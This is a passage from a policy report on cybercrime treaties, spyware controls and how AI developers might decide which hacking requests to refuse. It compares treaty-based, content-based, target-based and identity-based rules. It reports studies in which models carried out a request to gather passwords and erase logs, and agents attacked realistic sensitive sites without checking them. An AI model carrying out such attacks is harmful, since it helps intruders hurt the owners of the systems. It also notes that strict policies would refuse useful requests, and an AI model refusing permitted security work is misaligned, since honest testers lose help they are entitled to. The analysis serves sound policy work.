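| Norway | Making, obtaining and supplying programs and other devices | No |
| Ukraine | Making, obtaining and posting programs; making and obtaining passwords | Only selling, importing or sending it |
| Japan | Whatever its own statutes did not already punish | As far as those statutes do |
| United States | Tools for damaging data or disrupting systems | Yes, if the exploit is for a break-in |
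| Germany | Devices other than programs, and all possession | Yes |
| Andorra | Obtaining devices for use, and all possession | Yes |
| Argentina, Peru | All possession | Yes |
| Israel | Obtaining or importing anything, and possessing passwords | Yes |

The other 70 parties, or about six in seven, made no reservation to the article. That is good evidence of support, although a state can accept a duty without passing the law it requires. A reservation is also weak evidence of what national law says, because a state may punish conduct it has no duty to punish.

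Two countries made declarations that change the offence in other ways. Azerbaijan treats acts that pose little danger to the public as crimes only if they cause serious harm, and otherwise as minor breaches of the law. Georgia declared that a person can be liable for a device that is designed for crime or "can be adapted" for it. This wording leaves out "primarily" and would cover almost any program, including an ordinary port scanner.

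Argentina explained its reservation by saying that its criminal law has no tradition of punishing preparatory acts, such as possessing a tool. This is an objection to imprisoning people too early rather than a defence of hacking tools, so it has little force against a refusal, which punishes nobody. An Argentine lawyer could oppose making possession an offence and still want a model to refuse to give a thief the tool. The reservations therefore weaken the case for refusal less than one might expect from their number.

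A bigger problem is that fourteen parties have declared conditions on the offence of illegal access, and the tool offence depends on which kinds of access are crimes. Finland, Germany and several others require the intruder to get past a security measure. Canada and Chile require dishonest intent, which may protect a researcher who enters hospitals' servers only to warn them. States therefore disagree about whether such a researcher is a criminal, even though they agree that a thief is.

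It is too early to say how many states will limit the UN version, which allows the same opt-out. Norway, which signed in September, could exclude programs again. Meduza reported in August 2026 that the Russian government would submit the convention to parliament by the end of the year, but nobody yet knew how substantial its reservations would be or whether they would concern hacking tools.

### Hacking by governments

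Police and security services also break into computers. Access is a crime under the treaties only if it is "without right", and a government can have that right under its own law. According to the Council of Europe commentary, the Budapest Convention "leaves unaffected conduct undertaken pursuant to lawful government authority", such as maintaining public order, protecting national security and investigating crimes. Interception is also justified if the law authorises it for national security or to detect offences. Article 21 of the UN text, as published by the Council of the European Union, has a similar effect because it leaves legal defences and other rules on what is lawful to each state's own law.

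Suppose a security service buys a program from a private company and uses it to read the messages on an opposition politician's phone. A national law on public order gives the officers the right to do this, so they don't commit illegal access. The company didn't design the program for an offence, so it doesn't commit the tool offence by selling it. The two cybercrime treaties don't authorize the intrusion, and human-rights law may well forbid it, but neither treaty makes it a crime.

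The legal position changes if the politician has fled abroad. The service's national law gives it no authority over a phone in another country, and under Article 5, the UN Convention doesn't grant any either. The host country could treat the intrusion as illegal access, though it would rarely be able to arrest a foreign intelligence officer. Freedom House, an American non-profit that monitors political freedom, has identified 48 governments that target dissidents and refugees abroad. At least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

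Both treaties also require governments to have surveillance powers. Articles 29 and 30 of the UN Convention oblige each state to empower its authorities to collect data about communications in real time and, for serious offences, to intercept their content. The Budapest Convention contains similar duties. The treaties therefore distinguish lawful from unlawful interception mainly by whether the interceptor has authority, and each government decides what authority its own agencies have.

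### Rules for the trade in intrusion tools

Other international instruments deal more directly with companies that sell hacking tools to governments. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to tackle the spread and irresponsible use of what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which include spyware, software flaws and hackers for hire. The founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), also recognised a need for "legitimate and responsible development and use" of such tools.

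The participants followed this with a code for governments, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), which is "voluntary and non-binding". Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports that 27 countries have signed it, while British intelligence estimates that about 100 have bought such tools. Israel and India, where some of the sellers are based, do not take part. The code doesn't cover tools that governments develop themselves, and a state that breaks its commitments faces no consequences.

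The code does at least cover whether a government is using these tools responsibly, which the cybercrime treaties leave to national law. Its standards are domestic law, international law, human rights and the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told Panagiotopoulos that people disagree about what each of these means in practice. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, also found the measures of responsible use unclear and warned that the approach might help the tools to spread. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN human-rights expert, thinks the process has moved from denying that governments use spyware to embracing it.

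France and Britain have also been preparing a code for industry, which they expected to finish in November 2026. Their consultation highlighted the importance of vetting customers, which companies were doing unevenly. AI developers already vet customers through verified access, so this code may be more relevant to them than the one for states.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an older agreement on export controls among about 40 countries, including Russia and the United States but not China or Israel. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each then requires licences to export them under its own law. In 2013 they added to the lists systems for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", which roughly means software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

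Security researchers complained that the new controls also covered technical knowledge they needed to share across borders. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for cyber incident response or for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them).

Unlike the treaties' exemption for authorised testing, these exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, not on whether a system's owner gave permission. A researcher could therefore send the maker of the mail server a detailed account of a flaw, including how to exploit it, without an export licence. The exemptions wouldn't excuse the researcher for breaking into a hospital's systems to find the flaw. But they show that states can agree to protect work meant to fix flaws, which neither cybercrime treaty requires them to do.

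### Human-rights objections to the UN Convention

Critics of the UN Convention object more to its surveillance powers than to its article on tools. States must be able to use most of these powers to gather electronic evidence of any crime, not only those the treaty defines. They must also share electronic evidence of "serious crimes", which Article 2 defines as offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If a country punishes insults to its leader with up to five years in prison, those insults count as serious crimes. EFF warned during the negotiations that the draft's broad scope, secret surveillance and weak safeguards could let states abuse the convention, including against journalists who report on corruption.

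Supporters can point to Article 6, which requires states to carry out the treaty consistently with their obligations under international human-rights law. Under the same article, nothing in the treaty permits states to suppress rights such as freedom of expression. Article 24 requires safeguards on investigative powers, including proportionality. Iran thought some of these protections significant enough to force votes on deleting them in 2024, and Walker and Oliveira report that it lost every vote. According to Meduza, a state may also refuse to hand over data on the grounds of political persecution, and the treaty requires states to help with individual requests, not to store everyone's traffic.

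Article 6 is a safeguard for governments that want to refuse an abusive request. It is less useful to a journalist whose own government is the problem, because it relies on obligations that the government may already be ignoring. Article 24 leaves the details, such as review by a judge, largely to domestic law. If a state misapplies the convention, another state, but not an individual, can take the dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, unless the first state opted out of this process when it joined.

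A developer could borrow the definition of the tool offence without endorsing the surveillance powers, but that would weaken its claim to the support of everyone who signed. Walker and Oliveira found that many countries mainly wanted a wide scope for collecting data, and that they got it. Those countries may have regarded the article on hacking tools as a minor part of the deal.

### What the protocol talks could change

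The General Assembly has asked for a supplementary protocol that would, among other things, add crimes to the convention. UNODC's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* calendar lists the first negotiating session for 18 to 29 January 2027 in Vienna, the same dates as the session on the unfinished rules of procedure.

Anjum and Abdalla describe how far some proposals go. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI. It also has a catch-all for any other intentional unlawful act that uses computer systems and causes substantial harm. China wants to criminalise the intentional spreading of false information with AI. It also proposes that companies providing technical support, advertising or payment services could be liable if they knew or "should have known" that criminals were using those services.

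That last proposal could matter more to AI developers than anything in the existing treaties. The tool offence requires direct intent, but a "should have known" standard could make a company liable for carelessness. If delegates accept the proposal, its final wording would determine whether a chatbot that writes an exploit is providing technical support.

Many governments are resisting. The United States called the talks premature because the convention is not yet in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Brazil supports a protocol but wants it to exclude offences without international consensus. The European Union wants evidence of a gap before states create new crimes, and Britain, Norway and New Zealand have made similar arguments. Anjum and Abdalla add that the convention's wording is already technology-neutral, so using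 AI to commit a crime does not make it a new kind of crime.

A protocol is also some way off, because at least 60 states must join the convention before its members can consider adopting one, and only three have ratified so far. Without consensus, adoption needs a two-thirds majority, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. But a developer that promised to refuse whatever the UN treaties treat as a crime could eventually be committed to enforcing some governments' ideas of extremism or false information.

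### A journalist and a security service

Suppose a journalist learns that a government contractor keeps a list of people under illegal surveillance behind a badly protected login page. The journalist asks a model for a program that will get in and copy enough of the list to prove the story. The contractor will not give permission. In a country that has added no conditions to the offence of illegal access, the journalist is planning an offence and the program is a tool for committing it, so a rule based on the treaties would require the model to refuse. Many people would want the model to help, at least if the journalist had no other way to expose the surveillance. The same rule would let the model help the journalist search their own phone for spyware, because the journalist owns the phone and has agreed to the search.

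Now suppose an officer in the security service of the same country asks for an exploit to open a blogger's phone. A judge has approved the search under a law against insulting the president. The officer has legal authority, so the planned access is not an underlying offence and the rule gives no reason to refuse. Many people would refuse this officer but help the same service to open a kidnapper's phone. The two cases differ in what the government has chosen to punish, which is not part of the definition of illegal access.

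One could try to fix this by arguing, under Article 6 of the UN Convention, that an authorisation gives no right of access if it violates freedom of expression. This argument is reasonable in a court that takes human-rights law seriously, but Article 21 leaves the question to domestic law, and the judge in this case has already approved the search.

Neither treaty requires anyone to supply a tool, so a developer can still refuse the officer, but it would need its own reason for doing so. Although Anthropic's caution about customers that mainly serve intelligence or law-enforcement agencies has no basis in either treaty, it is more likely to protect the blogger than a rule copied from the treaties would be.

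## What would a refusal rule built from the treaties look like, and would it work?

A refusal rule built from the treaties would settle some easy requests but few of the difficult ones. The treaties' offence covering hacking tools depends on permission and intent, and a model usually has no reliable evidence of either. A rule based on the technical content of a request avoids this problem, but it treats an authorised security tester the same way as a thief.

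### The tool offence as four steps

Neither treaty contains a rule for AI systems, and no company is known to have derived one from either. The four steps below are an attempt to turn the elements of the tool offence into questions a developer could train a model to work through.

| Step | Question | Basis in the treaties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the item or action primarily for an underlying offence? | The design test | If not, help |
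| 2 | Is there evidence that the system's owner authorised the work? | The exemption for authorised testing | If so, help |
| 3 | Is there evidence that the user directly intends to commit an underlying offence? | The intent requirement | If so, refuse |
| 4 | What if the evidence is missing? | None | Undecided |

The word "action" in step 1 extends the rule beyond the tool offence to cover an agent that would enter a system itself. Step 1 doesn't apply to passwords, because the treaties' design test doesn't cover them.

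If a developer copied the treaties' offence on hacking tools literally, the AI would help a user who says they are planning a break-in and asks for a port scanner, because a port scanner is not primarily for crime. A more sensible rule would be to refuse anyone who admits a criminal plan, whatever they ask for. The treaties' articles on aiding an offence support this, because they cover help of any kind.

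Step 1 is also harder for a model than for a court, because an exploit the model hasn't written yet has no history to judge it by. Its only purpose is what the user intends to do with it, so the model can't complete step 1 without the evidence about permission and intent that it needs for steps 2 and 3.

### When the evidence is missing

A criminal court presumes that the defendant is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. The UN Convention requires states to give investigators ways to find that proof. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, investigators must be able to order people to preserve data for up to 90 days at a time, make service providers hand over subscribers' details, search computers, and make people who know how a system works explain it, within reason.

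The same treaty allows courts to infer intent from "objective factual circumstances" in money-laundering cases. Article 11 has no such provision, but prosecutors relied on similar evidence in the NanoCore case.

A model has to answer before any of this can happen. If its developer copied the court's presumption, the model would help unless it had proof of a criminal plan, and the thief would get the mail-server exploit by not mentioning the patient records. If the developer reversed the presumption, the model would refuse every tester who couldn't prove the client's permission.

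The treaties give no reason to prefer either helping or refusing by default. An AI has reason to be more cautious than a court, since a wrong refusal doesn't put anyone in prison and the AI's help, unlike an acquittal, can give someone a working exploit. But a developer can't work out from these differences how much more cautious the AI should be.

Asking the user for evidence helps only a little. Jones and colleagues conclude that AI agents cannot reliably verify authorisation, and note that users could easily forge the documents some models request. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, stating permission was associated with more refusals.

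### Six requests under the treaty rule

The table applies the four steps to six requests. It assumes that the model knows only what the user has written.

| Request | Step 1: for an offence? | Step 2: authorised? | Step 3: criminal intent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a published flaw works | No | Not needed | Not needed | Help |
| Check the user's own code for flaws | No | Not needed | Not needed | Help |
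| Write an exploit to test a named client's system | Depends on the user's purpose | Only the user's word | No evidence | Undecided |
| Write malware that encrypts files, for a "training exercise" | Probably | Only the user's word | No evidence | Undecided |
| Try leaked passwords on a live website | Yes, unless the owner agreed | No evidence | The user wants to get in, but may have permission | Undecided |
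| Probe a hospital's website uninvited, to report flaws | Yes, if the probe gets past a login | No, as the user admits | Yes, under a broad law on access | Refuse |

Three of the four requests that get past step 1 end at step 4, and none of them is unusual. Testers ask for exploits as a normal part of their work, and a website's own security staff may want to know whether leaked passwords still open any customers' accounts.

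The only clear refusal goes to the hospital researcher, who was the most honest. If the researcher had invented a contract with the hospital, the request would have ended at step 4 with the others. A rule that relies on what users say they are doing gives them a reason to lie.

That refusal also depends on national law. The Council of Europe commentary notes that some people oppose punishing every intrusion, partly because some "acts of hacking have led to the detection of loopholes". If a country punishes intrusion only when the intent is dishonest, or protects good-faith research as Belgium does, the same rule could lead the model to help.

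### A rule based on technical content

The main alternative is to ignore the user's stated reasons and judge what someone could do with the answer. Noa Linder, Meirav Segal and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, developed this approach in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (February 2026). They propose labelling each request along five dimensions.

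| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest and highest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Almost none; near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow, assuming an attacker is asking | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Non-expert; more than ten years' experience |
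| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for something similar | Extremely rare; extremely common |

Linder and colleagues use one collection of code to illustrate the levels of contribution. If a model checks the code for typing errors, it contributes almost nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for those flaws makes a meaningful contribution. If the model then finds systems with the same flaws and attacks them, it has done nearly everything.

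Technical complexity can count for or against helping. An expert-level answer gives an unskilled attacker abilities they didn't have, but it does the same for an administrator at a small hospital.

To develop the five dimensions, security and AI-safety experts wrote a range of harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and labelled them by technical substance alone. They then looked for pairs with the same labels that a reasonable policy might treat differently. For each pair they found, they redefined or added a dimension to capture the difference. They dropped dimensions that didn't help, and stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples.

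One pair of requests was for ways to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Both requests fall into the same category under three established methods of classifying attacks. Under the new framework, the Cisco request is rated as riskier, more complex and less common among honest users. This suggests that the framework's dimensions capture distinctions experts care about, but it doesn't show that refusals based on them would prevent attacks.

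### The paired requests

Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions. In both, the user had login details for a company's cloud storage and wanted the model to find files that probably contained passwords, copy them elsewhere and erase the record of what it had done. All three models refused the request that began with an explicitly malicious statement and complied with the other.

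Linder and colleagues call this an undesirable inconsistency, because the introduction did not change the actions. But the introduction matters a great deal under the treaty rule, because a user who announces a criminal aim supplies the evidence of direct intent that step 3 requires. The models were therefore right to refuse. They should not have complied with the other version, since few honest users need to collect passwords and then erase the logs.

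The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on stated intent alone, but it gives little reason to ignore intent altogether. Suppose a user says they are about to rob a hospital and asks how a published mail-server flaw works. The explanation gets the same mild labels as it would for a student, so a rule based only on content would allow it. Under a better rule, the AI would refuse users who admit criminal intent, but it would not take an innocent story as a reason to help. Admissions are more credible because users have little reason to invent them.

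A single pair of requests is not much evidence of how models generally behave. But the paper also reports that three models that complied with the request to gather passwords refused to help copy users' posts from websites that try to block automated collection. Those models were not basing their refusals on a consistent estimate of harm.

### The same six requests under a content policy

The framework doesn't determine which requests to refuse, and Linder and colleagues give three example policies without recommending any. The strictest uses only two dimensions, and allows a request if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would block a request to review a file of internet address settings and suggest security improvements, because the experts labelled it medium risk. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful requests. The policy's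 exact threshold is also unclear, because an appendix shows it refusing a request with low risk and moderate benefit.

The other two policies use all five dimensions. The stricter one, here called the middle policy, is the most useful to compare with the treaty rule. The experts didn't label the six requests above, so the labels in this table are estimates from the paper's descriptions. The results follow the paper's closest published examples, though none is very close to the request about leaked passwords.

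| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency | Middle policy | Treaty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a published flaw | Minimal | Low | Apprentice | Moderate | Common | Help | Help |
| Check the user's own code | Minimal | Low | Practitioner | Significant | Common | Help | Help |
| Exploit for a client's test | Meaningful | Medium | Practitioner | Moderate | Uncommon | Refuse | Undecided |
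| File-encrypting malware | Meaningful | High | Practitioner | Negligible | Very rare | Refuse | Undecided |
| Leaked passwords on a live site | Near-full | Medium | Apprentice | Moderate | Uncommon | Probably refuse | Undecided |
| Uninvited probe of a hospital | Minimal | Medium | Practitioner | Moderate | Uncommon | Refuse | Refuse |

The two rules give different results for the client's exploit because only the treaty rule considers the client's consent. If the tester could prove that the client had agreed, the treaty rule would require the AI to help, but the content policy would still require it to refuse. The content policy can be applied without that proof, but it gives the wrong result for an honest tester.

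The content policy is more convincing on the file-encrypting malware. The program could cause serious harm if it escaped, even if it was described as a training exercise. An authorised exercise would be lawful under the treaties, so refusing does hinder an honest trainer. But the trainer could probably use a harmless imitation that sets off the same alarms without locking anyone's files. Linder and colleagues note that a model can give a partial answer, an option that doesn't follow from a rule based on guilt or innocence.

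In the leaked-password case, the content policy weighs heavily against the user because the model would carry out the attack, not just help prepare it. This keeps the website's own staff from running the check, which the treaty rule would allow if they could prove that they worked for the owner.

An AI following either rule would refuse the hospital researcher, but for unrelated reasons. Under the treaty rule, it would refuse because the hospital has not agreed to the probe, and a change in national law could reverse that refusal. Under the middle content policy, it would refuse because the request is fairly risky and uncommon. The paper's more permissive policy allows a request with the same labels, so an AI following it would help the researcher even in a country where the probe is a crime.

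Changing one label can reverse a decision. In one of the paper's comparisons, the middle policy allows a medium-risk request with significant benefit if honest users often make it, but refuses it if they rarely do. A tester with an unusual job may therefore be refused because other honest users rarely ask for the same thing.

### What each rule leaves out

The disagreements are easier to understand if the decision is written as a comparison of two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the user is an attacker, *h* the extra harm an attacker could do with the answer, and *b* the cost of refusing an honest user. Refusing is the better choice when:

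*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

The treaty rule uses little besides permission and intent, which are evidence about *p*. The content labels are mostly about *h* and *b*. Frequency is the only one that is evidence about *p*, and Linder and colleagues call it a weak signal because honest administrators also do unusual things.

The treaty rule doesn't account for severity. A program for crashing one company's server and a program for shutting down a power grid can both meet the definition of a criminal tool. Severity matters mainly at sentencing, where Article 21 of the UN Convention requires penalties that reflect the gravity of the offence. States may also increase penalties for attacks on critical infrastructure. The Council of Europe commentary lets states exclude "petty or insignificant misconduct" from their offences. A developer could likewise exclude minor cases from a refusal rule, but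 the commentary gives no scale for measuring severity.

The tool offence also doesn't depend on whether the thief could have managed without help, although a developer has good reason to consider that. Nor does the treaties' exemption depend on how much the defender benefits. It is the same for a test that protects one laptop and one that protects a national health service.

The content rule's biggest gap is that it doesn't account for permission. If a tester with a signed contract and a thief ask for the same exploit, both requests get the same five labels.

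Its other weakness is a lack of public legitimacy. A group of experts came up with the dimensions, and each company would choose its own thresholds. Kolt and colleagues argue that law's main advantage as a guide for AI is its legitimacy, because democratic lawmaking is meant to be transparent and open to public participation. Legal decision-makers also often have to give reasons, which lets people challenge their decisions. Anthropic has invited researchers, civil society and governments to criticise where it draws its lines on hacking, but it makes the final decision.

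This argument supports the treaty rule less than it might seem, because governments agreed on the elements behind steps 1 to 3 but not on what an AI should do when the evidence is missing. A company that adopted the rule would have to choose that default itself and could not claim that governments had approved it.

### Rules based on the target or the user

Jones and colleagues propose a rule based on what the user wants to attack. It has three categories:

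- **Red:** government, healthcare, power grids and transport, where the model always refuses
- **Green:** practice systems and other obvious fakes, where it always helps
- **Yellow:** everything else, where the answer depends on context.

An agent would inspect the target before deciding, instead of accepting the user's description. Current models rarely do this. The researchers ran eight models against realistic versions of websites from the red category, and an agent examined the site and then refused because of what it found in only 18 of 800 runs. Many agents recognised a real website and carried on.

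No forged contract can get round the red category, but it would also stop a hospital from using AI to test its own systems. Hospitals are frequent victims of ransomware, so a permanent refusal could leave them less secure than the businesses in the yellow category. Jones and colleagues present their list as a starting point and want policymakers and security professionals to help refine it.

A rule based on identity depends on who is asking. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends giving defenders earlier or fuller access to AI's hacking abilities than attackers get. Under its three approaches, developers would promote low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks, and limit the most dangerous to a few defenders. They would choose those defenders by how securely they could use the model and how important their work is to others.

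The report acknowledges that managed access is complicated to run, and that denying access by default limits the benefits for everyone else, possibly including small businesses. One of its proposed schemes reduces this problem by having the operator of a very capable model do tests for other organisations. The operator could then confirm permission with each hospital directly, and neither the hospital nor an outside tester would need access to the model.

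| Basis of the rule | What decides the answer | Main strength | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the user wants it and whether the owner agreed | Separates testers from criminals as the law does | Honest people who can't prove it |
| Content | What the answer could do | Works for anonymous users | Testers whose lawful work is risky or unusual |
| Target | Which system is at risk | Protects the most sensitive systems | Hospitals and others that want testing |
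| Identity | Who the user is | Harder to fake than a story | Students, hobbyists and small firms |

### Content as the default, with verified authorisation as the exception

The obvious rule uses the content of a request to set the default answer and verified authorisation to change it. To illustrate this with the formula and some invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 100 unverified users who make such requests is an attacker, compared with 1 in 5,000 verified users, and that each wrong refusal costs an honest user about $500.

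| Request | Extra harm if the user is an attacker | Expected harm per unverified request | Expected harm per verified request | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a published flaw | $1,000 | $10 | $0.20 | Help everyone |
| Write an exploit | $100,000 | $1,000 | $20 | Help verified users only |
| Write file-encrypting malware | $10 million | $100,000 | $2,000 | Refuse everyone |

Helping is worthwhile only when the expected harm is below about $500. The explanation meets that condition no matter who asks for it. Even a good identity check doesn't bring the malware's expected harm below that limit. Verification changes the decision only for the exploit, so a company could leave most users unchecked and concentrate its checks on requests like that one.

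Real developers don't have reliable figures for any of these quantities, and money is a poor measure of harm to patients. They can use the content labels to rank requests without these figures, but the ranking can still be wrong because experts often disagree about labels. The experts who worked with Linder and colleagues disagreed over whether a particular task needed an apprentice's or a practitioner's skill, and their frequency labels depended heavily on where they had worked. The paper suggests basing frequency labels on data from real requests and combining several people's judgements for the other labels. A company would also need software to assign the labels automatically, which the framework doesn't provide.

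Anthropic already uses a version of this combination, and requires no verification for everyday secure programming. As in the table, an earlier version of its verification scheme let professionals apply for access to exploit development but did not let them unlock ransomware development through the ordinary application.

The weak point is still that companies mostly verify the user, not the owner's permission. When an agent carries out the test itself, its developer could require the owner to confirm permission directly. Many online services already make customers prove that they control a website by adding a code to its settings, and a similar check could show that the hospital had agreed to a test of its site. The check would be less useful when the user only wants the program, because they could test the hospital and then use the same exploit against someone else.

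Attackers may also split a task into requests that each seem harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can miss this because it labels each request in isolation. Verified accounts help a little, since a company can review everything a known customer has asked for. But attackers can avoid verification if each request looks harmless enough for the company to allow it from unverified users.

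Under the combined rule, a developer that insists on authorisation would still refuse the hospital researcher, because proving their identity doesn't give them the hospital's permission. The hospital could solve this by publishing a policy that invites researchers to look for flaws and limits what they may do. An agent could read that policy on the hospital's website instead of relying on the user's word. If the hospital has no such policy, the developer would refuse the researcher unless it adds an exception for countries that protect this work.
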